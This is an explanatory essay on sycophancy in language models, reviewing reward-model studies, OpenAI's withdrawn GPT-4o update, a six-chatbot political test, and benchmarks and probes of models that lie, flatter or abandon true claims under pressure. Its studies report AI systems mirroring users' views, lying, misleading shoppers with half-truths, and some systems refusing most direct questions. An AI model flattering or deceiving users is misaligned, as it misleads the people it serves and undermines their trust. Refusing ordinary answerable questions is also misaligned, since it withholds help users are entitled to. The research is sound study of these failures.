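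Researchers have tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added a user's mistaken hint, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user instead challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

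So the reward favoured the truth on most prompts. But these were mainly questions with known answers, which a conscientious rater could look up. The result would probably be worse on questions like the effect of a tariff, where checking takes an evening and raters may feel no need to do it.

The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted behaviour. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after full preference training than before it. Optimising for the reward therefore makes a model more truthful or more flattering depending on what the raters rewarded, which is good evidence that the reward is the cause.

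Reward models can also exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares four reward models with 2,500 of the human choices that developers had used to train them. Certain surface features were more common in the answers people chose, and the reward models often relied on those features more heavily than people had. The reward model in the worked example reproduced the raters' 68% exactly, but a real one might raise it to 75%.

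*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't show whether the rater found one better or merely more agreeable. This is right about more of the same data, since Shapira and colleagues find that the bias persists even when they assume unlimited data. But the bias depends on what raters prefer, so different raters, or the same raters with better instructions, could remove it.

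Another remedy is to correct the score. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction from agreeing answers that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. In the worked example, a deduction of about 0.75 points cancels the raters' preference and leaves the model at 20%. They have not tried this in practice, but they cite earlier work in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, even though users often invite it only through how they frame a question. The deduction also applies only when the user is wrong, so somebody must first decide whether the user is wrong. This is easy for trivia, but on tariffs it means choosing between the views of economists and the public.

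### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

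OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

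A thumbs-up button lets the person who asked the question judge the answer, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. The episode fits their conjecture, but OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also mostly described flattery and emotional validation, so the case is weaker evidence about false beliefs on public questions.

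OpenAI's tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. Users' approval could not reveal the problem, because the model had learned to win their approval. The tariff voter has the same problem when she checks her opinion with friends who share it.

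### Many audiences instead of one

The barber's customers mostly agree with each other, so he can please them all with one opinion, but a chatbot's users have more varied views. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that no single default could suit them all. A model trained on approval could learn to deal with such an audience in several ways.

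A model trained on human approval could learn to mirror its users' opinions. The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe favours whatever the user has said, so it can push the same model to agree with both protectionists and free traders about tariffs. A barber couldn't do this for long because his customers talk to each other, but chatbot users see only their own conversations.

When users reveal nothing about themselves, a model has no views to mirror and may adopt whatever slant its raters share. The biases of raters from opposing parties would partly cancel out on the questions Kahan studies, but Democrats and Republicans who didn't check the answers would reward many of the same mistakes about trade.

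Political slant in language models is well documented, but its source is unclear. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies and concludes that most leading models lean left, mildly or strongly, on polarised topics, although some studies found that the lean varied with the topic. Timoneda cites one study in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but gave moderate answers when asked to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Left-leaning raters could produce this pattern, but *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes it to the text that models learn from, noting that models with different designs and training methods lean the same way.

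Reward models get some of their preferences from pretraining text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models that other developers had made from two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model made from Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One made from Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices. In general, Llama-based reward models scored words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based ones gave higher scores to words about relationships. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference was durable.

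Those values don't correspond to left and right, so the experiment doesn't explain the political lean. It does show that a reward model's slant doesn't come from its raters alone, and that one can't infer the raters' beliefs from a model's output.

A model could also learn to avoid taking sides. Suppose raters are evenly split on abortion, and each prefers an answer from her own side to one from the other side 90% of the time. Each partisan answer then wins half its comparisons with the other. A third answer describes both positions and endorses neither. If raters prefer it to the opposing side's answer 85% of the time and to their own side's answer 40% of the time, it beats each partisan answer in 62.5% of comparisons. Training on approval alone would then teach the model to endorse neither side.

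### Six systems and 7,500 conversations

Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested how chatbots treat users with different politics. In July 2026 he registered a plan to study six systems: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. He ran 7,500 conversations, 50 for each combination of system, topic and type of user. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

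The users were scripts, identical except for a randomly assigned identity. For abortion, the identities ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each conversation began with seven turns that revealed the user's views, followed by a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and two further requests for a direct answer. Other conversations opened with the question, so the system had no information about the user.

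GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and scored the position from 0 to 10. An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. Both judges were also among the systems tested, which is a concern, but they agreed on 93.9% of classifications, and the main results held with either judge alone. A human coder's labels for 700 answers matched theirs reasonably well (a correlation of 0.74).

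| System | Abortion | Catalan independence | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Answered almost everyone and leaned towards the user | As on abortion | Same answer for everyone |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Refused almost everyone except some strong conservatives | Refused 96% of the time | Same answer for everyone |
| Grok 4.3 | Usually refused; otherwise leaned conservative, most of all with conservatives | Leaned against independence with everyone | Gave sceptics weaker answers |
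| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Usually refused; otherwise moved with the user | Answered, and moved with most users | Same answer for everyone |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Usually refused; otherwise leaned liberal, most of all with liberals | As on abortion | Same answer for everyone |
| Gemma 4 | Refused everyone | As on abortion | Refused sceptics about half the time |

The abortion scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT refused to answer only 7% of the time. Its average answer was 6.79 with no information about the user, 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. DeepSeek's answers moved much further, from 8.21 to 0.09, but it refused 76% of the time. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and refused 97% of the time with everyone else. Gemma refused all 900 times.

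Most systems refused so often that the figures for how far they moved are based on few answers. To test the results, Timoneda scored every refusal at whichever end of the scale would weaken them most. With that scoring, only GPT still showed a tendency to follow the user on abortion.

DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but their replies had already shifted towards users' positions while the users were describing their views. By the last of those descriptions, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 to strong conservatives and 6.91 to strong liberals. Timoneda had not planned this analysis in advance.

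All six systems agreed with the user's taste in pizza, even those most guarded about abortion. He concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy and that they could mirror people if allowed to. That seems right, although a system can agree about pineapple on pizza without saying anything false.

Climate change is the better test of whether a system will distort the facts. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics almost the same answers as everyone else, with averages within 0.2 points of each other on a scale where 10 stood for the scientific consensus. Gemma either stated the consensus or took no position, which it did in about half its answers to sceptics. Grok averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user but 6.78 with strong sceptics, and between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics fully supported their view. It also averaged only 8.35 with users who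 strongly accepted the science, so mirroring can't be the whole explanation. Pressing Grok to answer directly moved its answers back towards the consensus. No system condemned Nazism less strongly when the user was sympathetic to it.

These results count against the simplest fear, that training on approval makes a model tell everyone what they want to hear. Most systems contradicted the user on climate change, but the scientific consensus there is widely publicised, and developers know that journalists will test models on it. None of Timoneda's topics was like Caplan's, where experts largely agree, the public disagrees with them and hardly anyone checks what models say.

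At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns, a topic that had not come up before. Only Grok adjusted its answer to the views the user had expressed on abortion. Timoneda had also saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026. When it answered, that version agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so an audit that reported only averages would have shown little change.

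### Why outsiders cannot find the cause

Timoneda assigned identities to users at random, so he can say that a user's identity changed the answers, but he couldn't randomise how developers had trained the systems. Raters' preferences could explain why GPT leans towards its users, but so could a decision by OpenAI about how to treat users. Gemma's silence on abortion could come from raters who liked balanced answers or from a rule that Google wrote.

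Developers can put such a rule in many places. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and raters can apply them when they compare answers. A developer can also add hidden instructions to every conversation, block some questions before the model sees them, or alter answers before they reach the user. Developers can also adjust the reward itself. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models with a setting that raises or lowers the score of conservative arguments relative to liberal ones, and uses them to select answers for training other models.

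Timoneda's own theory is about companies more than raters. He argues that a direct answer on abortion can embarrass a developer, that telling different users different things looks like manipulation if anyone notices, and that refusing makes the product less useful. Each developer weighs these drawbacks differently. Grok's shift matched what its owner, Elon Musk, had said he wanted, but Timoneda accepts that it could have been a side effect of other training decisions. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the choices of different raters, with no other rules, and test each copy with the same scripted users.

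### What pushes towards the truth

A model first learns to predict text, which gives it most of what it knows, including what economists and their critics have written about tariffs. During preference training, the penalty for straying from the starting point preserves some of that knowledge. In the worked example, this penalty is why the congenial answer stopped at 53% instead of rising to 100%.

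Developers can also reward a model without relying on human approval. A computer can run a program the model writes or check each step of a formal proof. The score then depends on the result of the test, so reality hits back, in Yudkowsky's phrase. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours wrong answers, the developer has specified it badly and can fix it. But no program can check whether a tariff made a country richer, and the method works best on subjects where people seldom have political reasons to be wrong.

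For other questions, some developers have an AI system judge the answers by written rules. This avoids the raters' biases but may introduce others, since the judge also learned from text. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that the judge's preferences will partly depend on which model the developer started with.

Suppose the developer in the worked example tells the raters to look up the facts, and half of those who share the misconception do so and change their minds. These raters now prefer the congenial answer only 20% of the time, so overall it wins 47% of comparisons instead of 68%. Training then reduces its share from 20% to about 16%, rather than increasing it.

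A rater has no more reason than a voter to spend an evening studying trade statistics, because the harm from a false answer falls on everyone who later asks the model. The developer can give her a reason by checking a sample of her ratings and paying her for accuracy, but this may help little if she trusts the wrong sources.

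## Whether approval changes what a model believes or only what it says

Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the washing machine that tariffs make her country richer. Training on approval may have taught it only to give a more popular answer, leaving what it learned about trade intact. Or the training may have changed what it concludes about trade in every setting, even when there is nobody to please. Surveys of partisans are hard to interpret for the same reason, since some partisans give answers they don't believe to show support for their side.

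A developer who wants to fix the chatbot needs to know whether approval changed what it believes or only what it says. The developer can recover the accurate answer if only the chatbot's speech has changed, but someone has to teach it economics again if its belief has changed.

### What a belief could be in a language model

Researchers can study beliefs in a language model without assuming that it experiences anything. They look for an answer that stays the same, an internal state that tracks the truth, or a claim that the model uses when a task depends on it.

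Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a claim as a model's belief if the model asserts it when nothing pushes it to lie, and if its answers to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should say so when asked, and should also direct a traveller to Paris if he asks the way to the capital. This test needs only questions and answers, so it works on any chatbot. But it can't distinguish a belief from a claim the model has been trained to repeat. If raters everywhere rewarded the claim that tariffs create wealth, a model might repeat it to every user, however they worded the question, and it would pass the test whether or not it believed the claim.

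Researchers look for an internal state in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They collect activations for true and false statements and fit a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two apart. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function that reward models use. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits probes in the same way to detect sycophancy.

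A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers therefore also alter the activations to see whether the answer changes. A probe may also have learned something that accompanies the truth, such as how often people write a statement. That would be a serious flaw on tariffs, where the popular claim differs from the economists'. Probes for sycophancy have a similar weakness, since they might detect any kind of agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) guards against this by including cases of genuine agreement, as when a user says that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model agrees.

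The third test gives the model a task that depends on the claim. A researcher could ask it to plan a launderette's budget after a tariff on imported machines, without asking who pays the tariff. If the model says that foreign manufacturers pay all of it but budgets for more expensive machines, it is relying on a different claim from the one it states. Caplan drew the same kind of inference from his students' salary requests. Both inferences have the same weakness, because a model or a student may never have connected the two subjects.

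### Answers with and without pressure

MASK contains 1,500 examples, each built around a claim whose truth is known, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask a model about the claim three times in neutral terms, with two additional indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. They also give it a prompt that makes honesty inconvenient. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these prompts include instructions to hide facts from a user, requests for invented statistics, and unfinished drafts that already contain falsehoods. Another language model then identifies what each reply claims. The reply to the prompt that makes honesty inconvenient counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent neutral answer.

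Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often evaded the question or had no consistent belief, which did not count as lying. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

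The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, when it was no longer playing a role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

Telling the models to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the small Llama-2-7B and by 8.8% for a larger version. That instruction can't teach a model facts such as the poverty rate, so part of the problem must have been in what the models reported. Survey participants studied by Prior and colleagues also gave less partisan answers after a short message asked them to be accurate.

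MASK therefore shows that a model's statements can differ from its stable answers, but it doesn't show that approval causes the difference. A model that writes a misleading press release on request may just be following instructions. The benchmark also leaves out contested questions and prompts that might change what the model believes by offering new evidence. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the study, so the percentages don't describe today's chatbots.

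Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested newer models in longer conversations. They put five false claims to eight models available in October 2025 and to eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The claims were that the earth is flat, that the moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. The user appealed to friendship, argued that a model trained on data can't really know anything, exploited earlier concessions and criticised the way the model argued, but never offered evidence.

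Every model gave way to at least one kind of pressure. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and GPT-4o then described how ships on a flat earth recede instead of dipping below the horizon. The newer models resisted appeals to friendship better but eventually gave way to the sceptical arguments or the criticism.

This standard is demanding, since one concession in five attempts was enough to count, and suspending judgment counted the same as endorsing the falsehood. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people, and they accept that a model might have been accommodating the user without saying so. Their study shows that models can be talked out of almost anything, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

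Even so, the failure is nearly the opposite of the one Kahan describes. His partisans give unwelcome evidence too little weight, while these models abandoned well-supported claims without receiving any evidence against them. The models gave in only when they ran out of rebuttals. A person in that position might say that she can't answer the argument but still knows the earth is round. No model responded this way at the point where it gave in.

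### A shop assistant trained to satisfy customers

Neither study tested what training on approval does to a model. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after preference training. They borrow the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech indifferent to the truth.

The models worked as assistants in a simulated shop. A customer could see only the prices of three products and asked about a feature, such as whether a device supported 5G. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The assistant had private information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, showing that it lacked the feature, or leaving this unknown. The preference training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

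| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

With Llama-3-8b, customers were more satisfied after the training, but misleading half-truths about the products did almost twice as much harm to their purchases as before.

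To find out whether the model's beliefs had changed too, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave to each answer as its belief. They then calculated a Bullshit Index, which is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. Suppose a model is 90% sure that two washing machines have a quiet motor and 10% sure that two others do. If it says that only the first pair have quiet motors, the index is 0. If it says the same of one machine from the second pair as well, the index is about 0.42. If it says so of just one machine from each pair, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. A model that always said the reverse of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

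Preference training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became indifferent to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it.

This is the most direct evidence that approval can change what a model says without changing what it believes, but the beliefs were easy to keep accurate because the facts about each product were in the prompt. Beliefs about the world learned in earlier training might be easier to change. The index would also rise if the model's beliefs became less accurate while its claims stayed the same, so the conclusion depends on the multiple-choice answers being a fair measure of belief. Where the shop's information left the feature unknown, the model had no known fact to hide. It had learned to assert something pleasant without grounds, which is closer to what the tariff voter does.

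### Inside a model that is agreeing

Researchers can examine activations only in open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make them up. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied twelve of these models from five companies, focusing on attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Pandey ranked the heads first by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and then by how differently they responded to users with correct and mistaken opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads appeared on both lists.

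Pandey then silenced the shared heads in one model, Gemma-2-2B. Its rate of agreement with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey infers that these heads help keep the model from agreeing with mistaken users, and that when it does agree, it has still detected the error.

The evidence is weaker for some of the other models. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same when Pandey silenced its shared heads, but it was 50% both times. If half the statements were false, the model could have scored that by guessing, so the result doesn't show that any knowledge survived.

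Pandey also compared models before and after further training, which bears more directly on what approval does. Preference training turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B and made sycophancy 3.6 times as common, yet the two rankings of heads matched as closely as before (correlations of 0.846 and 0.848). When Meta retrained its Llama 70B model, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but 51 of the top 72 heads were on both lists, compared with 57 earlier. In two smaller models that Pandey trained against sycophancy, it fell by 93% and 46%, but probes carried over between sycophancy and false statements about as well as before.

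So training can make a model much more or much less agreeable without removing the mechanism that marks statements as false. But that mechanism may not mark the same statements as before. If Zephyr had come to represent the popular view of tariffs as true, the same heads could still be marking statements as false, and the rankings might not change.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that a model finds the right answer and then hides it. The researchers used science questions that three models answered correctly on their own but got wrong after a user suggested a wrong option. They ran each question with and without the suggestion, then copied activations from the run without it into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see at which layers this restored the correct answer.

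The user's opinion began to influence Llama-3.1-8B around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until after layer 16. By then the opinion was already steering it towards the wrong option, and the attention heads that normally retrieved the correct answer retrieved the user's instead. Removing a small set of earlier heads that carried the opinion greatly reduced sycophancy and left accuracy largely intact. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer.

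Both accounts could be right, since some heads might mark the user's claim as false while others retrieve it. In both, the knowledge remains in the sense that the model answers correctly again when the user's opinion is removed. But Chen and colleagues' model doesn't seem to compute the correct answer and then discard it. In that respect it is more like Caplan's voter, who never calculates the effect of a tariff, than like a partisan who knows the deficit fell and says it rose.

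These experiments mostly used trivia and exam questions, and their results may not carry over to politics. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving in on a fact from adopting a user's opinion. They fitted a probe to one kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other. The score is the probability that the probe rates a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe fitted to factual cases scored 0.98 on other factual cases and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.61.

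The two kinds of sycophancy therefore look much alike inside one model and quite different inside another. Baez and colleagues warn that accidental differences between their sets of conversations could explain some of this. Still, correcting for each kind separately reduced both further in Llama than one general correction did. Users treat the effect of a tariff partly as a fact and partly as an opinion, so a remedy tested only on trivia might fail on questions about tariffs.

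### Reasoning that arrives at the rewarded answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and approval could shape this text as well. If a developer scores only the final answer, training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever reasoning preceded high-scoring answers, whether or not it was sound. A model rewarded for telling protectionists they were right would learn to write arguments for protectionism. Since the model bases its answer partly on the reasoning it has written, those arguments could make the false answer harder to correct.

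*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) shows that users can distort a reasoning model's thinking by proposing a wrong answer. Before the reasoning began, probes could predict only slightly better than chance (55% to 68%) whether the model would agree with the user. Their accuracy was 8 to 18 points higher by the sentences where the model committed to an answer, so the agreement largely developed as the model wrote. The probes also detected signs of agreement that were not visible in the wording.

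A model's reasoning and its answer can go wrong separately, so *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that also process images, scores each on its own. An answer that adopts the user's mistake counts against the model even if the reasoning looks sound. More reasoning also does not guarantee more honesty. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering, its use of empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and of misleading half-truths by 11.5%.

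These results concern what users say and how researchers word their instructions, not what training rewarded. To isolate the effect of reward, a researcher would compare a model's reasoning before and after training that favoured one conclusion, using questions where the user expresses no opinion. If the model's arguments became one-sided after training, the reward would have changed more than how the model responds to users' opinions.

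### Playing a partisan

A model that argued towards a rewarded conclusion would be reasoning something like the way Kahan says partisans do. In 2025 Saloni Dash and colleagues tested for this resemblance by assigning political identities to models and giving them Kahan's gun-ban problem, in which people tend to misread a table when they dislike the result. They concluded that models with assigned identities show human-like motivated reasoning.

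But a model that plays a conservative is predicting what a conservative would write. Its training text contains many partisan mistakes, so a good imitation includes them, and the model could repeat them without believing them. To test whether it believes them, researchers could remove the identity and see whether the model reads the same table correctly, or give it a task that depends on the table while it is still in the role. Kahan's partisans can't drop their identities at a researcher's request, and their friends might object if they did.

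The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a chatbot's ordinary manner is also a kind of role it learned in training. If training for approval made a popular error part of that role, the chatbot would repeat the error in every conversation without being instructed to.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models without assigning them identities. They call these "base" models, meaning only that the models had no assigned persona. The term usually refers to models trained only to predict text, but these ten included ordinary products such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

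Pate and colleagues repeated four studies that had involved 8,558 people, this time giving the materials to the models. In one study, participants read about an energy law, and those who learned that they would have to justify their party affiliation followed their party more closely. The others covered subjects such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. The team checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support did the same to the models' support, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

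No model matched people closely. GPT-4o mini had the best result, 0.53 on the energy law, but it scored −0.26 on the study of oil drilling and immigration. Several models declined to answer so often that only three gave enough replies for all four studies. The models' opinions also fitted their own ratings of the arguments less well than people's opinions fitted theirs. Adding demographic identities to one study did not produce a match either.

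These results count against the idea that party cues affect models as they affect people, which is hardly surprising, since a model has no party membership to lose. They don't show that models are unbiased, because a model can differ from people and still be wrong. Approval should pull a model towards the user's side, but the main experiment didn't test this because the user had no stated side.

### Changed speech or changed knowledge

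The evidence suggests that approval mainly changes what a model says, at least about plain facts. The shop assistant could still identify a product's features in a multiple-choice question after it had stopped reporting them honestly, and Zephyr became more sycophantic while its internal mechanism for detecting false statements stayed in place. The small models in MASK became more honest when told to be honest.

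Nothing in preference training protects a model's knowledge. Training adjusts the same numbers that store what the model learned earlier, and it makes whatever changes raise the score. It may still leave alone facts that many other answers depend on. If a model stopped representing Paris as the capital of France, its answers about French politics, trains and history would also get worse, so training could raise the score without harming those answers by changing only what the model says to one kind of user. A belief with fewer connections could change with little effect on other answers. Caplan describes voters as inaccurate in similar areas, where their errors have little effect on them personally. Training on approval might therefore change a model's beliefs about economics while leaving its beliefs about geography intact.

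A researcher could test this by training two copies of one model. One copy would learn from the ratings of people who wrongly believe that foreign manufacturers pay all of a tariff. The other would learn from preferences unrelated to trade, to show the effect of extra training alone. The first copy's results would depend on which of the two hypotheses is true.

| Test after training | If only speech changed | If the belief changed |
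|---|---|---|
| A truth probe, fitted to unrelated facts | Marks the raters' claim as false | Marks it as true |
| A launderette's budget after a tariff | Allows for dearer machines | Keeps the old prices |
| The same question in an economics exam | Gives the economists' answer | Gives the raters' answer |
| Brief honesty training on other subjects | The earlier answer returns | The raters' answer remains |

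The exam is the weakest of these tests. A model that gives the economists' answer there may only be pleasing a different audience, just as a Republican paid for correct answers may guess what the examiner will accept. The budget is better evidence because the model isn't asked for an opinion, although it could get the budget right without connecting prices to the question of who pays. The probe also needs a check, since it may detect what textbooks usually say rather than what the model believes. If all four tests gave the same result, these weaknesses would be much less likely to explain it.

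The researcher would have to run the same tests before the preference training. Otherwise, they might blame the raters for a mistake the model had already learned in pretraining.
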